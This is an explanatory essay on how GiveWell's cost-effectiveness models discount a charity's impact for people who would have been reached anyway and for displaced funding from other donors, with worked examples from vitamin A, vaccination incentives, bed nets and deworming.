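# How GiveWell discounts a charity's impact for people who would have been reached anyway

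## The two discounts in GiveWell's models

GiveWell is a nonprofit based in San Francisco that evaluates charities. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started it in 2007, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Its staff study programmes in global health and development, publish their reasoning and recommend where donors should give. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026. *Our Top Charities* (GiveWell, 2025) lists four top charities. Malaria Consortium gives young children preventive medicine in the malaria season, the Against Malaria Foundation provides insecticide-treated bed nets, Helen Keller Intl supports the distribution of vitamin A capsules, and New Incentives pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to bring babies in for routine vaccines.

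GiveWell's researchers build a cost-effectiveness analysis for each programme, a spreadsheet model of the good it does per dollar. They convert benefits such as deaths averted and income gained into "units of value", where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Their benchmark is the good done by giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, counting only the extra consumption. GiveWell (2026) puts this at about 0.003 units per dollar. A programme at "10x" does ten times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. Until November 2025 the benchmark was an older GiveWell estimate for the charity GiveDirectly's cash transfers. GiveWell now thinks those transfers do three to four times as much good as it used to think, but it kept the benchmark close to its old value so that multiples from different years remain comparable. Since May 2026 its bar for funding a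 programme has been 6x. GiveWell describes the estimates as "extremely rough" and does not base its funding decisions on them alone.

Multiplying the number of people a programme reaches by the benefit to each overstates a grant's impact whenever some of that benefit would have happened without the grant. This can come about in two ways. A child who swallows a vitamin A capsule during a campaign might have received one at a clinic anyway, or another funder, such as UNICEF, might have paid for the campaign. The difference matters because a duplicate capsule does almost no good, but if UNICEF would have paid for the campaign, it will now spend that money on something else, which has some value.

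GiveWell's word for displacing another funder's money is "funging", from "fungibility". The opposite case, where a grant draws in money that a government or another funder would have spent elsewhere, is "leverage". GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) has a homely analogy in the wedding registry. If great-aunt Sally has already bought the toaster, you spend your money on something else. If other guests have bought half the cutlery, you may decide to complete the set. (GiveWell also uses "funging" for something that happens among its own donors: a gift to one charity lets it steer other donors' money to another, as GiveWell (2021) explains. The adjustment in the models concerns outside funders.)

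### Counting only the additional people

Counterfactual coverage is the share of the target group that would have received the service without the programme. In its simplest form the discount is

additional people = people reached × (1 − share who would have received the service anyway)

If a hypothetical campaign reaches 100,000 children at $1 each, and 30% of them would have received the capsule anyway, it reaches 70,000 additional children at about $1.43 each. The cost per additional child is the cost per child reached divided by one minus the share who would have received the capsule anyway, so an error in that share changes the result more where coverage is already high. Raising the share from 10% to 20% increases the cost from $1.11 to $1.25, while raising it from 70% to 80% increases the cost from $3.33 to $5.

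Where someone has run a randomised trial of the programme, analysts can subtract instead:

additional people = target population × (coverage with the programme − coverage without it)

If 50% of infants in an area would receive their vaccines without the programme and 65% receive them with it, the effect is 15 percentage points, or 15,000 additional infants vaccinated per 100,000. GiveWell models New Incentives this way. GiveWell (2023) estimates baseline coverage for each Nigerian state, takes the size of the effect from the trial of the programme, and assumes that the effect shrinks linearly as baseline coverage rises.

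The two formulas can give different answers if the analyst isn't careful about whom the percentages describe. Suppose a campaign reaches 80% of 100,000 children, and clinics would have served 30% of the whole group. Multiplying 80,000 by 70% gives 56,000 additional children, while subtracting 30% from 80% gives 50,000. Which is right depends on how many of the children reached by the campaign would have gone to a clinic anyway. If the campaign is equally likely to reach clinic-goers and everyone else, 56,000 is right, and total coverage with the campaign is 86%, because some children the campaign missed went to a clinic. If the campaign reaches every clinic-goer, 50,000 is right. A trial that measures total coverage in both arms accounts for this overlap, but an analyst working from a baseline survey has to guess it.

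Both discounts appear in the vitamin A model. In GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* (2025), $1.95 million pays for a year of capsules for some 950,000 children in Guinea, at about $2 a child. The row "Proportion of children who would have received VAS without this program" (VAS is vitamin A supplementation) is 18%, so the row "Number of additional children receiving VAS as a result of the program" is 950,000 × (1 − 18%), or roughly 780,000. GiveWell multiplies that by a yearly death rate of 1.1% and by the 5.5% reduction in deaths it credits to the capsules, which gives about 470 deaths averted. Older documents, such as Rethink Priorities' *Vitamin A usage in different countries*, call the "Proportion of children" row the "double treatment" parameter.

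The other discount is among the percentage adjustments near the end of the model, labelled "Adjustment for diverting other actors' spending away from VAS (funging)". For Guinea it is about −25%, a larger reduction than the one for people whom clinics would have reached anyway. GiveWell's staff are also less sure of it. Their 25th-to-75th percentile range for funging, −36% to −5%, would put Guinea's overall result of 11x anywhere from 10x to 14x. The equivalent range for coverage, 15% to 26%, moves the result only between 12x and 10x.

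### Whether the additional children are typical

Multiplying the additional children by an average death rate assumes that they would benefit as much as the average child the programme reaches. The estimate is too high if they are at lower risk than average, and too low if they are at higher risk. GiveWell acknowledged both possibilities when it funded vitamin A in Madagascar in 2023.

Suppose the 30% of children in the invented campaign whom clinics would have served face twice the risk of death of the other 70%. The average risk across all the children is then 1.3 times the risk of the other 70%, so the model overstates the deaths averted by 30%. If the 30% face half the risk instead, the model understates the deaths averted by 15%.

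For vitamin A, age is a specific reason to worry about overstatement. GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2024) explains that clinics mostly give capsules to the youngest eligible children, those of 6 to 12 months, because they come in for immunisations. Deaths are concentrated at the same ages, so the children whom only a campaign reaches are probably older and less likely to die. GiveWell did not model this effect explicitly, but set its estimate of counterfactual coverage, then 25% in most countries, slightly higher to account for it. By the December 2024 grant, GiveWell had a correction for the possibility that campaigns reach children with below-average mortality, though it was grouped with other benefits and downsides.

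Distance plausibly has the opposite effect. A family that lives too far from a clinic to go for a capsule may not go for measles or diarrhoea either, and its children would then be at greater risk of death than their age suggests. A single average death rate cannot capture both effects, and which is larger could well differ between districts.

### The same campaign counted twice

A rival campaign can get into the model through either discount, and if nobody is watching it can get in through both.

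Suppose clinics would give capsules to 20% of the 100,000 children in a district, and there is a 30% chance that UNICEF would run the campaign if Helen Keller did not. Assume for simplicity that UNICEF's campaign would reach all the same children, and that the money UNICEF saves if Helen Keller runs the campaign would do no good elsewhere. Subtracting the 20,000 children the clinics would reach leaves 80,000 additional children, and the 30% chance of a replacement campaign lowers the expected number to 56,000.

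Now suppose an analyst estimates counterfactual coverage as the share of children who would receive capsules by any route without Helen Keller. That share is 44%, made up of the 20% reached by clinics and a 30% chance that UNICEF's campaign would reach the remaining 80%. The coverage discount alone then gives 56,000. If the analyst also applies the 30% discount for funging, the figure drops to 39,200 and the grant looks 30% worse than it is. Leaving out the funging adjustment would avoid this, but because UNICEF's campaign is already counted as coverage, the analyst would then give the grant no credit for whatever UNICEF does with the money it saved.

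GiveWell separates the two discounts by how a child would otherwise get vitamin A, but it draws the line differently in Nigeria. Outside Nigeria, the coverage row includes only the chance that a child would get vitamin A on a routine visit to a health facility, which ranges from 15% in Niger to 29% in Burkina Faso. The funging adjustment includes the chance that another campaign would reach the child, which ranges from 22% in Cameroon to 43% in Burkina Faso. In Nigeria, the coverage row combines routine visits and low-coverage campaigns, at 44% on average across the states in the grant. The funging adjustment there includes only the chance that someone else would have paid for a high-coverage campaign, which is 17% to 22%. GiveWell usually guesses that there is a 10% chance the national government would step in, but uses 5% in Nigeria because the coverage figure there already includes campaigns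 run by others.

This works in principle, but limited campaigns are hard to classify. GiveWell thinks a government might run one without Helen Keller's support. In Nigeria, that possibility belongs under coverage. Elsewhere it has to go under funging, which GiveWell models as the chance that someone would replace Helen Keller's spending, even though a limited campaign would replace only part of it. Confusing the two discounts would matter most in Burkina Faso, which has the highest figure for both among the grant's countries outside Nigeria. Its cost-effectiveness, at 6.9x, was also below the 8x bar that GiveWell applied at the time, though GiveWell funded it anyway on qualitative grounds. GiveWell says it plans to make the Nigerian method and the other one consistent.

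Timing also matters for bed nets, because the alternative to a campaign this year is often the same campaign later. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell projected 33 months between campaigns with the Against Malaria Foundation's money and 42 months without it, and reduced the programme's value by 30% to account for this. It separately estimated that the foundation's spending would crowd out 15% of the money from the big malaria funders. These two corrections need the same care as the vitamin A ones, since somebody else presumably pays for the later campaign. A correction's position in the spreadsheet also affects the estimates. In August 2023 GiveWell moved the spacing adjustment from a list of supplementary factors to the section "Number of people covered", and its estimates for nets and seasonal malaria medicine fell by between 1% and 16%.

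### From total cost to the charity's own cost

GiveWell used to treat costs borne by others differently. In 2011 it counted every cost of a programme equally, whoever paid, reasoning that it didn't understand leverage well enough to use a more sophisticated method. From 2014 to 2016 it discounted some costs that fell on others. For example, it counted half the value of the time teachers spent handing out deworming tablets, and left out what the tablets cost the drug companies that donated them. By the end of 2016 the model had a handful of these adjustments, some of them hard to find because they were included in the cost per treatment. For its recommendations in late 2017, GiveWell replaced them with explicit estimates for every charity.

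In a 2018 blog post, GiveWell explained the change with an example about magic pills. A charity spends $5,000 on pills. This is certain to cause the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and the combined spending saves 1,000 lives. If the government had spent its $5,000 as usual, it would have saved 250 lives.

| Method | Cost counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
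| 2011 | $5,000 + $5,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| 2014–16 | $5,000 + 50% of $5,000 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Since late 2017 | $5,000 | 1,000 − 250 | about $6.67 |

The figure in the middle row is 50% because the government's usual spending saves one life per $20, while the pill programme as a whole saves one per $10.

Let *C* be the charity's spending, *G* the government's, *L* the lives the pills save, *A* the lives the government would have saved otherwise, and *d* the value of the government's usual spending relative to the pill programme, dollar for dollar. The 2011 cost per life is (*C* + *G*) / *L*, the 2014–16 one is (*C* + *dG*) / *L*, and the present one is *C* / (*L* − *A*). If the government's usual spending were as good as the pills (*A* = 500), all three would give $10. If it were worthless (*A* = 0), both later methods would give $5. For any value in between, the present method gives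 a lower cost per life than the 2014–16 method. Someone deciding where to send $5,000 wants to know what will be different because of it, and the present method is the one that measures this. Here the difference is 750 lives.

The switch helped charities that worked alongside governments and drug companies. Compared with counting all costs equally, it made the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, look 2x as cost-effective, because GiveWell estimated that governments and drug companies bore about 60% of the costs and would mostly have put those resources to less valuable uses. It made the Against Malaria Foundation look only 0.8x as cost-effective, because GiveWell expected it to crowd out some other funders of nets. The 2014–16 fixes had already given the deworming charity much of its boost, and compared with those, the new method made it look only 1.2x as cost-effective.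 The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, since renamed Unlimit Health, is no longer a top charity, and GiveWell warns that the numbers in the 2018 post are out of date, though it still refers readers to the post for the approach.

The vitamin A model for Guinea applies the same approach to real inputs. Delivering a capsule there costs $1.39 in total, but GiveWell uses $0.91 to calculate how many children a grant reaches, leaving out the donated capsules and the government's in-kind contributions. Later it subtracts what those resources would have achieved elsewhere. Each $1 million from Helen Keller draws in about $460,000 of staff time and other in-kind support from the government, and about $75,000 worth of capsules from the charity Nutrition International. These resources would have produced about 2,751 units of value in other uses. GiveWell multiplies this by 55%, the chance that nobody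 else would have paid for the campaign, and subtracts the resulting 1,513 units from a total of 60,187.

That comes to −3%. The spreadsheet's adjustment for leverage is negative, even though leverage makes the programme look better, because the lower cost per capsule already includes the gain. The adjustment subtracts what the government and Nutrition International gave up.

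## Surveys, trials and past grants as evidence of who would have been reached

Once a programme has arrived, nobody can observe how many people would have received the service without it. GiveWell estimates that number from surveys, control groups and figures from before and after a grant, and sometimes it guesses. Occasionally the estimate is easy, as with seasonal malaria medicine for children. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), a review in which GiveWell staff looked for faults in their own research, puts coverage from other sources at virtually nil because GiveWell has heard of no way for children to get the medicine except through campaigns. Vitamin A is much harder, because clinics, government campaigns and charities all hand out the same capsules.

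### Surveys and desk estimates for vitamin A

In April 2021 GiveWell recommended $7.5 million for Helen Keller Intl to expand into new Nigerian states. It assumed that 5% of children would get vitamin A without the charity, a rough guess it used everywhere Helen Keller worked. In its lookback on the grant, GiveWell puts the figure at about 45%. The estimated share of children who would not get vitamin A without the charity therefore fell from 95% to 55%, which alone should lower the estimated impact by about 42% (0.55 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.58). GiveWell reports a fall of about 45% in one place and about 40% in another, a difference that rounding could explain.

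The charity delivered about 11 million capsules in the first two years, as GiveWell had expected. But GiveWell lowered its estimate of the deaths this averted from 2,200 to around 450, according to the corrected July 2025 figures in its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*. The coverage change alone would have lowered the estimate to about 1,270. Most of the remaining drop comes from a lower estimate of vitamin A deficiency, which GiveWell now thinks affects 14% of young children in Nigeria instead of 25%. That revision and a smaller one for measles and diarrhoea cut the estimate by roughly 60%. Combined with the coverage change, they bring it to about 510 deaths averted, which accounts for nearly all of the fall.

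GiveWell had no figures for coverage without Helen Keller in the five states the grant paid for, so it took the 45% from an average of other Nigerian states. The limited local data are mixed. Government records for the first half of 2021, before Helen Keller started, put coverage at 0% in Adamawa, about 10% in Taraba and between 17% and 30% in Akwa Ibom. Such records usually overstate coverage, but these span only six months, which may have been unusual.

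Some evidence also comes from Akwa Ibom and Ekiti, two states where Helen Keller stopped work after 2022 because GiveWell's first state-level estimates put them below its bar. Much of the drop in their estimates came from a change in how GiveWell applied the old vitamin A trials to present conditions. Helen Keller told GiveWell that coverage then fell from over 80% to around 60%, and by August 2024 no new partner had replaced it. At face value, 60% is well above GiveWell's 45% and suggests that the charity added only about 20 percentage points. But the figure comes from government records that GiveWell hasn't checked, and some effects of the charity's training may have lasted after it left. Helen Keller blamed the decline on the lack of a handover plan. GiveWell is unsure, because health workers in both states had named funding as the main obstacle before the charity arrived.

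A survey before the first campaign would have helped a great deal. At least three of the five states had no outside partner at the time, and GiveWell says it missed an opportunity to have them surveyed. It also has doubts about Helen Keller's later surveys, which reported coverage of 95% or more in several rounds, because distributors apparently knew in advance which rounds the surveyors would check.

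For other countries GiveWell turned to desk research. In October 2023 it commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to estimate how many children would get vitamin A without GiveWell-funded campaigns. Over six weeks, the researchers reviewed public documents on 16 countries, went through survey data from the charities and interviewed 13 experts, according to Rethink Priorities' *Research in Brief*. Existing surveys mostly don't measure how many children would get vitamin A without campaigns. In Guinea, a 2018 national survey found that 41% of children had received vitamin A, but that figure combined routine visits with campaigns. Rethink Priorities used the lower end of the survey's range and a rough estimate of how many children get capsules at clinics to estimate that 15% would get vitamin A without the campaigns, with an 80% interval of 5% to 25%. Using either end of that interval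 instead of 15% changes the estimated number of additional children reached by about 12%.

Because the data were so limited, Rethink Priorities recommended one figure for each group of similar countries. It suggested 15% for most countries with GiveWell-funded campaigns, 35% for Burkina Faso, and 45% for Kenya, Madagascar and Nigeria. It suggested 50% for most countries without such campaigns.

These figures don't account for how people might respond if the campaigns stopped. Caregivers might take their children to clinics more often, and other funders might move their budgets. Either response would raise the estimates. The funging adjustment already covers other funders, but GiveWell's model has no similar adjustment for caregivers. A parent who expects a campaign twice a year has little reason to make a trip for a capsule, and a survey taken while campaigns are running can't show what that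 parent would do without them. The 15% is therefore probably too low, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

GiveWell has continued to fund vitamin A. In September 2025 it recommended a grant to help Côte d'Ivoire and two Nigerian states move from campaigns to routine delivery, according to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*. In April 2026 it estimated a cost of $1,000 to $8,500 per life saved, depending on the place. The original trials found a 19% reduction in child deaths on average, but GiveWell now expects between 1% and 11%, with a median of 4%, as its researcher Stephan Guyenet explained in GiveWell's *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*. A 2021 survey in Nigeria put deficiency at either 54% or 1.2%, depending on the laboratory measure. The uncertainty about coverage is modest compared with that discrepancy, which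 GiveWell is funding a study to investigate.

### The New Incentives trial

GiveWell has evidence from a randomised trial of New Incentives' own programme. The research firm IDinsight ran the trial in the Nigerian states of Jigawa, Katsina and Zamfara. It began in July 2018, and the final survey ended in February 2020. The trial compared vaccination rates where New Incentives offered payments with those in a control group. The payments raised coverage of key vaccines by 14 to 21 percentage points, according to GiveWell's *New Incentives* (2024).

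A control group avoids most of the problems with the vitamin A figures. It includes caregivers who would have gone to the clinic anyway, and it reflects the effects of any government drive during the trial. But the results cover only three states in the years of the trial, and New Incentives now works in many more places.

To apply the trial result elsewhere, GiveWell estimates that 36% of infants in the trial states would have been vaccinated without the programme, weighting each vaccine by the deaths it prevents. With the same weighting, the payments raised coverage by 21 percentage points. Since 64% of infants would otherwise have gone unvaccinated, the programme persuaded the caregivers of about a third of them (21 ÷ 64). GiveWell assumes it persuades the same share everywhere. Coverage would rise by about 10 points in a state with a baseline of 70%, and the estimate for Sokoto, where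 the baseline is 23%, is 26 points.

GiveWell checked this rule against trials elsewhere. In Kenya, where coverage was already 82%, payments with text-message reminders added 4 to 8 percentage points, and the rule gives 6. In Zimbabwe, cash added 6 points to a baseline of 70%, where the rule gives 10. An Indian trial found a gain of 33 points from a baseline of 6%, close to the 31 that the rule gives, but part of that gain came from reliable vaccination camps. Camps without incentives reached 18% coverage, so the incentives added only 21 of those points. The rule seems moderately accurate at best, and it may overstate the programme's effect in states with high coverage.

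Vaccination also rose substantially in the trial's control group. Jessica Cohen, a global health researcher at Harvard, raised this concern when she reviewed GiveWell's work. GiveWell replied that it had shared the concern but that, according to independent surveys, at least half of the rise was due to a regional increase in vaccination. A rise shared by both groups doesn't bias the difference between them, but it matters for later years because the programme has fewer caregivers left to persuade as coverage increases.

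GiveWell dealt with this by extrapolating the trend in vaccination coverage from 2013 to 2021, before New Incentives expanded, according to its *Lookback* (2025) on the charity. The 2024 review found that the model assumed a rise of roughly 1.5 points a year, while surveys in several states had shown 5, and warned that GiveWell might be overestimating the programme by about 10%. GiveWell then added surveys up to 2023, the latest of which showed coverage falling or rising more slowly. It cut the assumed yearly decline in the unvaccinated population from 5% to 2%, which raised its estimates by 8% to 20%. GiveWell has no comparison data from areas outside the programme to settle which trend is right.

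The payments also go to many caregivers who would have come anyway. It costs about $18 to enrol a child, but between $58 and $153, depending on the state, to get one additional child vaccinated. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that only 12% to 31% of enrolled children are additional. New Incentives is still a top charity, because enrolment is cheap and vaccines prevent a lot of deaths. But its estimated cost-effectiveness is sensitive to small errors in that share. If GiveWell thought that 85% of enrolled children would have been vaccinated anyway and the truth was 88%, the cost per additional child would be a quarter higher than it believed.

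More recent data come from surveys that New Incentives carries out in areas it has expanded into, with analysis by IDinsight. Two years after the baseline, coverage had risen by 22 percentage points for the tuberculosis vaccine, 25 for the first dose of the five-in-one vaccine and 18 for measles. These gains are similar to the trial's, but they include the background trend because the surveys had no control group. If tuberculosis vaccine coverage would have risen by 1.5 points a year without the program, 3 of the 22 points would have happened anyway. At 5 points a year, 10 would have. GiveWell acknowledges that a national survey in 2023–24 generally found smaller gains than the charity's own surveys, though the national survey's state samples are small and include areas where New Incentives doesn't work.

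GiveWell's lookback on its first $17 million to New Incentives raised the estimated deaths averted from 4,300 to 7,900. The increase reflects a fall in cost from about $40 per enrolled child to about $20. The lookback adds little evidence about how many children would have been vaccinated anyway. Alex Cohen, who leads the team behind the first lookbacks, said in GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that GiveWell is still extrapolating from the old trial. That trial also didn't show what happens when payments stop. GiveWell guesses that vaccination would then fall slightly below the level it would have reached with no programme, and reduces its estimates for new states by 10% to 30%.

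### Before and after a grant

Trials are rarely possible for technical assistance, where a charity helps a government run its own programme better. Governments usually want help for a whole country or for the regions that need it most, which leaves no natural control group.

Since 2013 GiveWell has given about $10 million to Evidence Action, a nonprofit, to help Indian states run National Deworming Day, when schools give children tablets against worms. In five states with government figures, coverage rose from about 55% before the assistance to about 80% three years after it began. If the grants caused the whole rise, they did about 25 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark, according to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on the programme. GiveWell's best guess is 8 times, with a 25th-to-75th percentile range of 2 to 16. In effect it credits the grants with about a third of the rise, or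 8 of the 25 percentage points. The range reflects only uncertainty about what would have happened without the grants, not about how much deworming helps children.

One can fairly object that this rests on very weak priors. GiveWell describes its assumption about coverage without the grants as a rough forecast, and it seems defensible to credit the grants with almost any share of the rise. Evidence Action chose states with low coverage and many infections, where the government might have made a special effort anyway. Coverage that is unusually low in one year also tends to recover. GiveWell has to supply its own belief about Indian health departments, which the model then converts into a multiple of the benchmark.

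GiveWell concedes most of this but argues that school deworming reaches so many children that even a single-digit gain in coverage could meet its bar. On the proportions above, a gain of 9 points would give about 9x, slightly below the 10x threshold that the lookback uses but above the 6x bar used since May 2026. GiveWell also interviewed officials in one state, who said that Evidence Action kept drug orders from lapsing and helped with logistics. But Evidence Action's staff were present, and GiveWell was unsure why the government wouldn't have done some of this itself.

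The coverage figures are also uncertain. Evidence Action's surveys and the government's data often differ, with neither consistently higher, and GiveWell didn't pay for a baseline survey. GiveWell (2026), a review of five technical-assistance programmes, puts the rise in deworming coverage at 10 to 20 percentage points instead of 25. For iron tablets in Indian schools, Evidence Action's surveys showed a rise of 34 points, while government data showed 17.

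| Programme | Estimate at the time | Best guess in retrospect | 25th–75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming, India | none | 8x | 2x–16x |
| Iron and folic acid, India | 12x | 8x | 3x–15x |
| Pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | 5x | 9x | 2x–13x |
| Syphilis tests, Liberia | 14x | 12x | 3x–18x |
| Malaria vaccine, three countries | 12x | 14x | 12x–16x |

The malaria vaccine has a narrow range because the uncertainty was mostly about when the rollout would have happened without the grant. GiveWell is fairly confident that the grant brought it forward by a year. For the other four, GiveWell has to guess how far coverage would have risen.

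In Tanzania, GiveWell found a partial substitute for a control group. It funded Results for Development, a nonprofit, to help the government keep clinics supplied with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia. The share of facilities with amoxicillin rose from about 50% in 2017 to about 90% in 2022. Surveyors also tracked paracetamol, benzylpenicillin, and zinc with oral rehydration salts, which the grant didn't target. In the 2026 webinar, GiveWell researcher Adam Salisbury said that these had generally become more available too, but more slowly. If amoxicillin availability would have grown at that slower rate without the grant, the grant's effect is the difference between the two increases.

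That is a big assumption. The written review says that packs combining zinc and rehydration salts became less available, and suggests this was because the government could replace them with sachets, which had nothing to do with the grant. If so, a comparison with the packs would overstate the grant's effect. The comparison could also understate it, because Results for Development helped the ministry forecast demand for other supplies, which may have improved stocks of the comparison medicines too. I would trust the comparison only slightly more than a simple before-and-after figure.

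### What the red-team reviews changed

The Nigerian vitamin A guess was part of a wider problem. In late 2023, about five researchers spent two weeks on each top charity. GiveWell classed it as a mistake that it had not fully accounted for people who get the same service elsewhere. For bed nets, it had assumed that only about 5% of people would get one outside a campaign, based on trials about 30 years old. Since those trials, clinics had begun to give out many nets at immunisation and antenatal visits.

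GiveWell now estimates that without campaigns 23% of children under five would use a net in Nigeria, 28% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Chad, and 29% in Zambia. The change lowers cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25%. The coverage formula gives about the same answer for Congo, a fall of 24% (0.72 ÷ 0.95 = 0.76), although the old figure was for having a net and the new one is for using it. GiveWell says the change didn't alter any grant decision. It now states its coverage assumptions on its charity pages and plans to fund more baseline surveys, but it has done little to explore paying for nets through clinics instead of campaigns.

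GiveWell has also tested its estimates for bed nets against data from Congo, where provinces held their net campaigns at different times. Its researchers compared children born just before a campaign with children born just after. Cohen said in the webinar that the result was close to the 25% reduction in child deaths that GiveWell had expected. Families in both groups could get nets from clinics, so the comparison already accounts for those nets without a separate guess about coverage, provided nothing else changed in those provinces at the same time.

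## Whether another funder would have paid, and how credit is shared

Surveys and trials can show how many people would get a net or a vaccine without a campaign. They can't show whether somebody else would have paid for the campaign, because once GiveWell pays, the other funders no longer have to decide. GiveWell guesses at the probability and discounts the grant accordingly. In simplified form, the share of the grant's value that survives is

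remaining value = (1 − p) + p × r

Here p is the chance that another funder would have paid, and r is the value of that funder's next-best use of the money relative to the programme's value. The grant gets credit for the whole programme with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, the programme would have happened anyway, and the grant adds only what the other funder does with the freed money. If that use is as valuable as the programme (r = 1), displacement doesn't reduce the grant's impact.

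In June 2024 GiveWell illustrated the discount with Malaria Consortium's seasonal medicine. The two largest malaria funders are the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools money mainly from governments, and the US President's Malaria Initiative. GiveWell put the chance that one of them would step in at 20% in the Nigerian state of Sokoto and 65% in Togo, and valued the Global Fund's alternative spending at about 14% of the medicine programme. Using 14% for both funders,

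Sokoto: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.14 ≈ 0.83

Togo: 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14 ≈ 0.44

GiveWell's overall estimates were about 30x for Sokoto and 11x for Togo. Without the discount for other funders, they would have been about 36x and 25x, so Togo's estimate would have been lower even if nobody else had been likely to pay. If GiveWell had applied Sokoto's 20% figure to Togo, Togo's estimate would have been about 21x, closing roughly half of the gap.

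The value of r depends on the programme as well as the funder. Ben Millwood, a reader of GiveWell's blog, asked whether a malaria funder's next project might be nearly as good as the one GiveWell was funding. GiveWell replied that it valued displaced Global Fund money at about 4.5x, based on how the Fund had reallocated unused grants, and money from Gavi, the vaccine alliance, at about 2x. A use worth 4.5x is a seventh as good as a programme at 32x but nearly half as good as one at 10x, so displacement reduces the value of the best programmes by a larger proportion. For nets in Chad, a 25% chance of displacement produced a discount of only 16%.

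### Where the probabilities come from

For malaria medicine, GiveWell's researchers started from a prior of 25% and adjusted it for each place. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, on a December 2024 grant for nets in four countries, explains the process in more detail. The researchers looked at how the two big funders had changed their budgets after the Against Malaria Foundation entered a country, and interviewed both funders, national malaria programmes and other experts. They settled on 15% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 20% for Nigeria, and 25% for Chad and Zambia, though they thought anything from 0% to 50% was plausible for Zambia.

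In Chad, the President's Malaria Initiative didn't pay for nets, and the foundation had supported only one earlier campaign, so the Global Fund had little reason to count on the foundation when setting its budget. But the Fund's register of unfunded requests listed $22.5 million for a net campaign in Chad, roughly the amount GiveWell planned to give. The Fund sometimes meets such requests with money left over from other grants, which GiveWell thought possible but unlikely in this case. These considerations are sensible, but the 25% figure can't be calculated from them.

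The interviews also have a weakness, because a malaria programme that wants nets has a strong incentive to tell GiveWell that nobody else will pay for them. GiveWell admits that it doesn't fully understand how the President's Malaria Initiative divides its money between countries.

Another reader, Angelo Tomedi, asked why GiveWell didn't use 1%, 5% or 80% for the Sokoto and Togo figures, and whether it was pulling the numbers "out of a hat". Chandler Brotak replied for GiveWell that the figures are "necessarily subjective guesses", that a grant decision needs a single best guess, and that GiveWell publishes ranges to show its uncertainty. The ranges are wide. GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) puts the funging adjustment for nets in Uganda at −32%, with a 25th-to-75th percentile range of −58% to −14%.

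I think the reply is adequate for Sokoto, because the programme would still come to about 21x if p were 50%. The choice of p matters more for Togo, where raising it from 65% to 80% lowers the estimate to just under 8x, which was the bar for top charities at the time. Lowering it to 50% gives about 14x.

A better test is to see what happened to campaigns that the foundation considered but didn't fund. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) followed up on five of them.

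| Campaign | Nets under discussion | Who filled the gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 2013 | over 3 million | Global Fund and several others | 6–9 months |
| Senegal, 2013 | about 600,000 | President's Malaria Initiative | about 6 months |
| Togo, 2012 | 500,000 | Red Cross and UN Foundation | at least 18 months |
| Nigeria, 2013 | 0.5–1.8 million | a major funder | committed within about 2 months |
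| Cameroon, 2013 | 2–12 million | Global Fund and government, for mid-2016 | about 3 years |

GiveWell took this as some evidence that the foundation's nets don't simply replace nets that others would have funded. But somebody eventually paid, or promised to, in all five cases. So p is close to 100% here if it means the chance that anyone would ever have paid, but one in five if it means the chance that someone would have paid promptly. In most of these places, a grant would have provided nets sooner, and the value of that depends on how fast the old nets wear out. In Congo, more than 80% of children under one slept under a net just after a campaign, about 50% did two years later, and GiveWell predicts about 20% after three years. A six-month delay is bad, but a three-year delay leaves most children without a net.

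Five cases from 2012 and 2013 aren't enough to determine what p should be today. The foundation chose which campaigns to drop, and GiveWell didn't establish that lack of money caused every delay. One of the few later cases is in Nigeria, where Helen Keller left two states and no new partner had come by August 2024. In December 2025, GiveWell gave itself 5 out of 10 for its work on how it affects other funders. It had planned to review more "close calls" but had not begun most of its planned work on the subject.

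GiveWell paid the Center for Global Development, a think tank, $197,000 to investigate why other funders don't fill these funding gaps if the programmes are so cheap and effective. Justin Sandefur, who leads the project, planned to interview health ministries, aid agencies and large foundations. GiveWell expected a report by February 2025, and by April 2026 its staff had a draft, according to GiveWell's podcast.

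The formula also covers only one campaign. The Global Fund considers how much it expects other donors to give when it divides its budget between countries, and GiveWell usually commits its money afterwards. Any displacement would therefore probably occur in the next funding cycle, which GiveWell doesn't model.

A charity can also move money between its own programmes. Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, which analyses charities, objected that GiveWell typically used a flat 5% for this risk at charities with several programmes and 0% at charities with one. It used 0% for the deworming charity SCI, although SCI also did other work, such as sanitation. Joshi suggested 10%, which would have lowered GiveWell's estimate for SCI from 13.5x to 11.7x. His figure is also a guess (the geometric mean of 1% and 100%), but he is right that the share of a charity's income that donors leave unrestricted would be a better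 guide than a flat rate.

### How the 2025 aid cuts changed the estimates

In December 2024 GiveWell set aside about $10 million for nets in Congo's Ituri province, on condition that someone paid to deliver them, which it thought the Global Fund might do. Then the US government, the Fund's largest donor, cut foreign aid, and the Fund reduced its malaria budget for Congo by 12%, or $35 million. In August 2025 GiveWell lowered its estimate of the chance that another funder would pay for delivery, from 15% to 5%, and paid the $9.6 million itself (GiveWell 2026).

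The lower probability reduced the funging discount from over 10% to 4%. GiveWell's overall estimate for Ituri still fell, from 19x to 16x, because it also lowered its estimate of how many people use their nets and raised its estimate of how many nets are lost to insecurity. In February 2026 the Global Fund's Congo team said that it might after all be able to keep its original commitments for the year. Those commitments never included Ituri, so 5% may still be right, but the evidence for p can go out of date quickly.

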